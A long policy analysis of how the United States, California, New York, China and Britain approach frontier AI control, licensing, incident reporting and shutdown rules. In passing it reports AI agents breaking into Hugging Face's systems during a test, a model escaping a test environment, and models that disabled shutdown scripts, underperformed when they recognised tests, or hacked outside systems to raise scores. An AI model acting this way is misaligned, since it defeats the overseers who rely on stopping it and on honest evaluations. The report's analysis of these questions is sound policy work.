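The executive order issued the same day imposes no controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies are now to use the new term for all AI, including spam filters, while campaigners use "superintelligence" only for the systems they want to ban. A statute can define the term itself, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does, but voters who hear that someone wants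 to ban superintelligence may reasonably be unsure which meaning is intended.

### What happens when a company breaks its word

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Older laws could still give it some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells its customers that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive.

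When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. In mid-October, however, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

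This FTC measure is the only federal one of the year that companies cannot decline. It began in the summer, before the accord existed, so the FTC is not enforcing the accord. It mainly covers what companies have already done and told people, so it is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model before release.

Private lawsuits are another check after the fact. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a Californian law against unauthorised computer access. The plaintiffs argue, apparently with support from the state's frontier AI law, that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. If a court agrees, companies will have a stronger financial reason to keep agents under control during tests, at least where they can afford to pay for the damage.

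### Is voluntary review a licence in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that the framework is "voluntary" in name only and that Trump has taken control of frontier model releases "through the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It says the president decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release models to the public, all without authority from Congress.

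The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order, presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NSA's threshold determines only which models are covered, and the order sets no pass mark, so a model cannot fail the review.

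The dispute depends on what happens to a company that refuses to take part. Legally, it can release its model anyway. In practice, refusing may hurt the company, because the same government buys AI, controls chip exports and decides whom to investigate. Basu calls Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters, and a company whose leader is seen that way might well hesitate to refuse a White House request. Ropes & Gray, which has no obvious interest in attacking the president, describes the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), written for corporate clients.

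The best evidence on whether the order amounts to licensing would be what happened to a developer that refused access or ignored a request to wait. No such case is public, so "licensing" overstates what the order does, though it may describe fairly well how the largest companies behave. The FTC's inquiry does not settle the question, because there is no public evidence that the agency chose its targets for their attitude to the framework.

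If the think tank is right, the result is worse than an ordinary licence for nearly everyone. A company applying for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal, but the June order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. The public would have no assurance either, because a president who can informally delay a model can also approve one without proper scrutiny. Publishing the procedure would answer much of the criticism without making the review compulsory.

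### Who does the testing

The June order gives the leading role to the NSA. Ropes & Gray stress that this is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. The choice makes sense for hacking, where the NSA's expertise is hard to match, but less sense for judging whether a model deceives its supervisors. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has an interest in models that are good at this. That interest may sometimes conflict with a hospital's interest in getting its software fixed.

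CAISI is a civilian body, but critics doubt its independence too. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its comments on a proposed federal framework, the think tank Institute for Security and Technology objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even chemical and biological capability. The proposal would have CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models it evaluates. The institute adds that several of the proposal's duties depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal doesn't define.

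Some cooperation is unavoidable, since the companies have the models and much of the knowledge. Aircraft regulators rely on manufacturers' engineers for the same reason. But CAISI has few alternatives if cooperation fails. Its access depends on the companies' consent, so a reputation for harsh findings could make the next agreement harder to get. It also answers to the Commerce Department, whose head serves a president who wants American AI to dominate. A law that guaranteed access and required CAISI to publish its methods would help more with its dependence on the companies than with its position under the Commerce Department.

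### California's vetoed shutdown rule

California came close to requiring much more control in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

The bill defined a shutdown as halting the model's training, the model itself and all versions derived from it, as far as the developer controlled them, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would have had to describe in advance when it would use the shutdown and, before using it, consider whether stopping the model might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who were training such models.

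SB 1047 also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, at the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom wanted rules that considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting,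 made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

Newsom was weighing benefit, but he did not estimate it or name a product that the bill would have blocked. The shutdown requirement would probably have sacrificed little benefit, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually switch it off already, and being able to shut a model down takes away no benefit until someone does it. Newsom did not discuss that requirement separately in his message. Most of the lost benefit would have come from the ban on unreasonable risk, since a developer unsure what a court would call unreasonable might delay a useful model or keep it out of California.

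His two complaints also imply opposite changes to the bill. It covered too few models if small ones are equally dangerous, and too many if large ones mostly do harmless work. Both can be true when size is a poor guide to danger. The incidents disclosed in 2026 are some evidence that size is a useful guide, as they came from some of the largest developers. But those developers also run the most tests and have the most to disclose, so smaller companies may have had incidents that nobody reported.

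### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report favoured transparency. He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year to the day after rejecting SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

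| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Yes | No | No; the legislature's first version had one |
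| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover safeguards, outside evaluations, protection against theft and the response to incidents. The developer must publish a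 report on each new frontier model before releasing it. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

Under SB 53, the company still decides how much control is enough. The law would require it to maintain a tested stop mechanism only if its framework promised one. Unlike a voluntary pledge, SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue a company that ignores its own framework or misleads the public about it. The accord of 29 September asks for an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not require, but nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord.

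California goes further than the EU in regulating unreleased models. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A company using an unreleased model to design the next one would have to consider that risk but could then continue.

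The rules on incidents are less demanding. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so agents that break into another company's systems without injuring anyone do not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Companies often discover such behaviour during tests, and could dispute whether a particular test was designed to provoke it.

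The penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue risks $1 million for a violation in California, compared with up to $600 million under the EU's 3% rule. It may worry more about bad publicity, or about plaintiffs using its published framework in court, than about the fine. But the laws sacrifice little benefit, because they delay a model only by the time it takes to write the report and exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. SB 1047 would have sacrificed more benefit in exchange for a real limit on what companies could release.

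### Congress and the states

The administration's complaint about a patchwork of fifty regimes applies poorly to these two laws, since New York amended its act to resemble California's. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The complaint applies better to laws on hiring systems and chatbots, which differ more between states. In its December 2025 order, the administration created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

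The White House proposed to Congress a framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. In the House, the draft Great American AI Act would have suspended conflicting state laws for three years in exchange for a light federal framework. Enterprise DNA, a technology vendor and not a strong source, describes the bill as bipartisan and says it stalled over its treatment of state law.

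The effect on SB 53 would depend on the meaning of "conflicting". If the word covered only state rules that a company could not obey together with the federal ones, SB 53 would probably survive. If it covered any state rule on the same subject, the reports and whistleblower protection could disappear for three years, a long time when the most capable models change every few months. The EU's AI Act also stops member states from adding their own restrictions, but companies there accept substantial duties in return for uniformity. A light federal framework would give American companies uniformity while requiring much less of them.

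A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would do more at federal level by providing for oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. The text, dated 22 July, comes from Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and its full name refers to independent evaluation and reporting. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the text on her website, which suggests some interest across party lines. But at the end of September the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and called consensus "elusive".

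In November 2026 Democrats won both houses, and they take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of all these measures will have to reintroduce them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Trump has opposed federal AI legislation, and without his signature a bill needs two-thirds of both houses. The two sides could still make a deal in which Democrats accept limits on state laws in return for compulsory testing. It is doubtful that Democrats would offer this, because they govern California and New York.

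The new majority could demand the August framework without the president's signature, because congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. The White House might resist, and the NSA's benchmarks would stay classified in any case. But if a committee obtained and published the procedure, smaller labs could finally read the rules, and outsiders could check whether companies are really free to refuse.

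## Development and security together: China

China's government holds that a country can develop AI quickly and keep it secure at the same time. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called AI a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and he wanted it to be "always under human control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). *The fine steed and the dialectics of AI development and governance* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that a horse without reins may run wild.

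Neither the metaphor nor TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) tells an official what to do when a safeguard holds back a useful product. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. In a single sentence, the framework gives development and security equal weight, calls innovation the first priority, and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. An official could use it to justify almost any balance between development and security.

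### What "controllable" means

Chinese officials constantly call for AI that is "secure and controllable". The word covers three different aims:

- **Operational control** means that users and developers can stop, correct or restrict a system while it runs. Only this is controllability in the sense used so far.
- **Content control** means that the state decides what AI systems may produce and spread.
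- **Supply independence** means that no foreign government or company can cut off the chips, software and services that Chinese AI needs. The usual phrase is *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable".

A hospital's AI assistant could have any of these without the others. Staff might be able to halt it at any time, but it might run on American chips whose supply the US government could cut off. Another assistant might run on Chinese chips and refuse every banned political topic, but ignore a doctor who tells it to stop changing prescriptions.

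TC260's framework lists risks of all three kinds: models that keep running when told to shut down, attackers who manipulate models into producing illegal output, and countries that use export controls to cut off supplies. The binding rules, which began with content control, cover these risks much less evenly.

### Assessment before launch

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. The measures also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

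A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Registration is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because companies have waited for official acceptance before launching. Baidu, for example, waited for approval before opening its chatbot Ernie to the general public at the end of August 2023.

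A 2024 technical document from TC260, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, shows what such an assessment looks for. The provider tests the model on questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also tests it on questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse at most 5% of those. Neither test measures whether anyone can stop the model, but the second helps keep it useful, because without that limit a provider could pass by making the model refuse anything remotely political.

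The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The first draft, in April 2023, did not include this exemption. The exemption lets a factory build an internal planning tool, or a laboratory run experiments, without waiting. It does little to weaken content control, since an internal tool reaches few people. But it leaves a large gap in operational control, because an agent can escape from its developer's computers before any public launch, as OpenAI's agents did during a safety exercise.

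Later binding rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content. A synthetic video must carry a visible notice, and its file must contain hidden data that identify the provider. Platforms check for these marks and label suspicious files themselves. The labels and hidden data help viewers recognise a fake and help the authorities trace its source, but they do not give anyone more control over a running system.

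### Companions that disappeared

In July 2026 China began to regulate AI companions, such as virtual partners and chatbots that console lonely people. Five agencies issued the measures, which apply to services that simulate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction.

Guo (2026), in *New rules on human-like AI interaction services take effect*, reports that the rules prohibit content that endangers national security or incites subversion, encouragement of self-harm, excessive flattery, and emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions. The same binding text therefore covers both content control and user protection. Protecting users from manipulation does not fit any of the three meanings of "controllable" well and is closer to trustworthiness.

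According to *Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen take their agent features offline* (Zhen, 2026), providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. Providers must carry out a security assessment and report it to the provincial regulator before launching a service or adding such features, after a major technical change, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that providers have done this.

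Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba responded by removing features from their chatbots, which are three of the country's biggest. Tencent dropped agents from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba announced that the agents in Doubao and Qwen would stop on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Users lost characters they had built and their conversations with them. They also lost tools that had nothing to do with companionship, although the measures explicitly exempt customer service, work assistants, education and research when they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

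This is a rare case in which some of the forgone benefit is visible. The companies withdrew these tools although the regulator had not refused them. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Song and Wen (2026), in *New rules on human-like AI take effect*, that they did so mainly because of high compliance costs and uncertain risks. Nobody knows exactly when a conversation becomes "emotional interaction", so companies preferred to withdraw everything.

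The loss is smaller than it first appears. Doubao directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could build new characters. Doubao had also just introduced paid features for office work, so it had a commercial reason to shift its effort. There were also real harms to prevent. In 2025 Chinese media reported that a companion app had sent sexual content to a ten-year-old girl and encouraged her to cut herself, even after she gave her age. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, argues in Science and Technology Daily's *Human-like AI services must not cross red lines* (2026) that the measures are guardrails and not a brake. That describes the text fairly, but the companies did cut back what they offered.

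### Guidelines for agents

Of China's AI rules, those on agents come closest to addressing operational control. In May 2026 the CAC and two other departments issued guidelines on agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says developers should get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

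For an AI purchasing agent, intervening might mean freezing an order, blocking might mean cutting off its access to the company's bank account, and recovering might mean cancelling orders it already placed. The EU's rules on human oversight contain little about recovery, although it matters a great deal with agents because their mistakes may spread before anyone notices.

The document is an "implementation opinion", a type of policy paper that sets out what the government expects of agencies and companies. Such opinions normally set no penalties of their own. The document also promotes AI agents and names 19 typical uses for them (Zhou Yuan, Wang and Li, 2026, *AI agents spread as "digital employees" enter every industry*).

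A separate set of rules from March 2026 covers research and development as well as finished products. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review the work, and some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. A committee could ask whether people can stop a system, but its task is much broader.

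### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

TC260 has discussed loss of control since the first version of its framework, in 2024. In that version, it said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle guards against risks to human survival.

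Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 of the framework recommends building human control into critical stages of an AI system, so that humans keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which presumably lets an operator halt a system with a single command. The two complement each other because a circuit breaker acts faster than a person can, but only on dangers its designers foresaw, while an operator can respond to unforeseen dangers if she notices them in time.

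Version 2.0 also grades AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Because the grading includes intelligence and scale, it could cover a general agent that a list of uses would miss. But the criteria are still broad, and TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt them.

Version 3.0, released in September 2026, gives a good reason to doubt one-click control. It cites reports of models that, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Other models deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether AI can be controlled and interrupted, and whether safety tests are valid. A stop button is of little use if the agent can edit the program behind it, so the mechanism has to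 be outside the agent's reach, for example in the power supply or in an account it cannot enter.

Neither version is binding, and their influence comes through the technical standards that follow them. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling had taken effect by that autumn. Standards for circuit breakers could be developed in the same way, though it is harder to check whether an agent will stop than whether a video has a label.

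| Document | Kind of control it mainly concerns | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Content control | Yes |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Content control | Yes |
| Companion measures, 2026 | Content control, with protection of users | Yes |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Operational control | As policy guidance, normally without penalties |
| Safety frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | All three | No |

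### Two statements in November 2026

Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that China still has no single national AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the country would speed up work on one.

Zhou Yifei (2026) reports in *How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs* that Wang promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If these cover development as well as public release, they could close the gap left by the 2023 exemption. Companies would be encouraged to voluntarily disclose risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised to limit the burden on companies through reasonable transition periods, regulatory sandboxes with room for mistakes, and regular reviews to change rules that no longer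 fit.

The statement is good evidence of what the government intends, because the planning agency has great influence over economic policy and a foreign ministry official had already told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into such a law. But the statement creates no duties, because only the national legislature can pass a law. Wang gave no draft or date, and did not say whether a stop mechanism would be compulsory.

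The second statement is much more alarming but carries less administrative weight. On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's essay *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. TC260's first framework had stated only that such a future could not be ruled out.

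*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The journal published the warning again on its website on 27 November, in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026), so its editors evidently stand by it.

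The warning is a short passage in a long essay about international cooperation. Qing Yuan names no model that has shown these signs and does not call for a pause. The essay argues that AI should stay under human control, with red lines that nobody may cross, but that industry should also have "reasonable" room to experiment. It does not specify those red lines, though a reader who took the warning literally might expect it to.

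### Adoption as a target

Meanwhile, the government is trying to get AI into almost every part of the economy. Under its "AI Plus" policy, the State Council wants more than 90% of the relevant users to have adopted smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2030. One survey found that the share of companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026.

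Zhou Yuan, Wang and Li give examples of the benefits. At a warehouse of the telecoms company ZTE, an agent moves frequently used parts closer to the production line overnight, which has cut the distance travelled to collect them from over 400 kilometres a month to 160. An employee of the dairy company Mengniu who had never learned to program built an agent that diagnoses sick cows, and farms now get a treatment plan in two hours instead of a day and a half. Both examples come from companies describing their own success. Adoption targets count how many people use AI and don't measure how much they gain. The same article cites a KPMG survey which found that 88% of companies had put agents into their systems, but only 24% had earned a return.

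The target may be compatible with operational control. A researcher quoted in the article says that agents are still too unstable on long tasks to enter companies' core operations, and the reporters add that privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and uncontrolled behaviour are holding back wider use. Better ways for people to intervene might therefore raise adoption. The danger is that local officials, who can easily report an adoption rate, will push for adoption in places where nobody has checked that people can stop the agents.

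### Models that nobody can recall

China's support for open models brings the three meanings of "controllable" into conflict. Zhou Li's *From technological change to global governance* (2026) describes how three leading Chinese developers released their best models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own servers. Zhou Li says these models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones. Xi also encouraged open source in his speech.

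Open weights increase supply independence, since a hospital with its own copy of a model does not depend on the developer to keep the service running. Users also gain operational control, because they can inspect, modify and switch off their own copies. But the developer loses operational control over every copy it does not run. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in Kimi K3, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The state also loses some content control, because users abroad can retrain a model to answer questions it was built to refuse.

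TC260 acknowledges much of this. Version 2.0 of its framework warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Version 3.0 says that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards.

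Two events in the summer of 2026 illustrate a risk and a benefit of open models. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Open weights make such behaviour harder to contain, because no one can withdraw the copies already downloaded. In July, however, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the break-in it had suffered by OpenAI's agents, after strict safeguards had made American models less useful for the task.

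### Benefit, safety or political control?

Experts disagree about what China gains in return for the benefit it gives up. Sheehan and Singer think the main reason for the binding rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They judge that, overall, China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also see signs of change, because the technical detail of version 2.0 may be adding substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety.

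Several Chinese scholars see more concern for the public. Xue says regulators take a specific use, identify its social risks and write rules for those risks. Chen Liang, who heads a law school for AI in Chongqing, expects the companion measures to steer companies away from making their products as addictive as possible. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0 because it brought existential dangers into policy. These scholars were writing or speaking in Chinese state-controlled or officially supervised outlets, where few people would say that a rule mainly protects the party, so their silence on that point is only weak evidence against Sheehan and Singer.

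How much benefit China gives up for control depends on the kind of control. It clearly gives up benefit for content control, because companies wait for assessments before launch, chatbots refuse some legitimate questions, and people lose access to information, a loss not measured in any official document. It has given up much less for operational control, because the documents that deal with it most directly are mostly guidance. Supply independence also reduces benefit whenever a company has to use a slower domestic chip, but it protects against foreign governments, not AI.

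The companion measures are harder to classify, because the same assessment covers both subversive content and the manipulation of lonely users. Doubao gave only "product adjustment" as its reason for removing its agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the removal was due to politics and how much to protecting children.

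## General principles and lighter duties: the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Singapore all say that people should stay in control of AI, but they have put little of that into binding law. The United Kingdom relies on older laws and voluntary testing. South Korea has a broad AI act with small fines, Japan has an AI act with no fines, and Singapore mostly publishes advice. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, so these governments largely deal with systems developed outside their jurisdiction.

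### Britain's existing regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. For example, the data protection authority deals with AI systems that misuse personal data, and the medical devices regulator deals with those that read scans.

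The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this approach in February 2026 in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that existing laws apply to AI as they do to older statistical methods. Asked which regulators could block a risky system before anyone used it, he named only the conditions that a 2025 data law places on automated decisions. In most other fields, regulators check compliance after release. When a committee member pointed out that medicines need prior approval, Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet.

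The approach works well for familiar harms. For example, a job applicant can bring a discrimination claim whether a manager or a program rejected her. It works less well when a harm falls between two regulators, or when nobody has looked for the gap. Narayan said the government had found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and was seeking powers to cover them. But he had not seen a review of gaps across all sectors, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own.

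For frontier models, Britain depends on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests models before release and helps developers fix the problems it finds. It has about eight times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But it is not a regulator, and developers can refuse to give it access to a model. In February Narayan saw no reason to change this, because AISI's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally".

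Seven months later AISI lost some of that access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration later dropped the request. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will have access.

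Seventeen days is more than half of the 30 days that the American government may take for its own review, and is long enough for a developer to release a model that AISI has not seen. A British law compelling access would have given the companies a legal reason to resist pressure from Washington, at least for models they wanted to sell in Britain, though it would not have removed that pressure.

Narayan still doubted the need for a law that autumn. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he claimed Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer Breese consulted said Narayan was overstating the law. Owners can sue a developer that trains on their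 material without a licence, but a developer that buys licences may train whatever it likes. Copyright law also doesn't stop a dangerous model trained abroad from being used in Britain.

### The turn of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a much more urgent position. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called it a core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and published a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

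Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
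4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors.

The first guardrail is that AI should be both trustworthy (it "does what we want") and controllable (people can "step in"). The third goes further than the American accord of September, which lets each company pick its auditor. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the experts might work inside the AI laboratories. They could then see models in training, but they might become less independent the longer they stayed.

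The fourth guardrail concerns benefit. Burnham told the committee that governments should always be thinking about "how we maximise the benefit while closing down the risks". Proposals on AI safety rarely make benefit a main condition, and including it gives countries that mostly want growth a reason to sign. But the guardrail includes no rule for when benefit and control conflict, and the word "always" in the core principle leaves little room for compromise.

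Burnham spoke of control "at every level", which could mean that a person must approve each decision an AI system makes, or only that a person can monitor the system and switch it off. If a hospital system adjusts drug doses in intensive care every few seconds, patients would lose most of the benefit if someone had to approve each dose, but very little if a nurse could see what the system was doing and switch it off. The looser meaning is more plausible, since Britain has already legislated for cars that drive themselves if they are as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

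Keeping AI away from bad actors may also reduce its benefits. Burnham wants developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". In July Narayan praised open-source software for letting a child without money build useful programs, and he wanted the same for AI (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). A developer cannot choose who downloads an open model, so for the most capable models the government will probably have to give up one of these aims.

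A new Cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham, is to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its risks. This could help with a problem shown by Narayan's evidence, that each minister knew about the gaps in only one department. It also means the same people will consider both benefit and control. But a Cabinet committee coordinates ministers and cannot give orders to companies.

### Principles first, a bill later

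Burnham told the parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepts that safeguards might have to start earlier. The government has not set a timetable for a British AI bill.

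Two parliamentary committees had wanted stronger regulation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less able to find faults. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. Two days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

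Britain has a fair argument for seeking agreement with other countries first. It cannot inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, and a shared standard would spare companies a separate set of British rules. But the plan needs the consent of governments that may refuse. In September Burnham offered Britain to the United Nations as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. If the United States does not agree, Britain will have to accept vaguer principles, go ahead without the country that has the leading developers, or legislate alone after losing a year.

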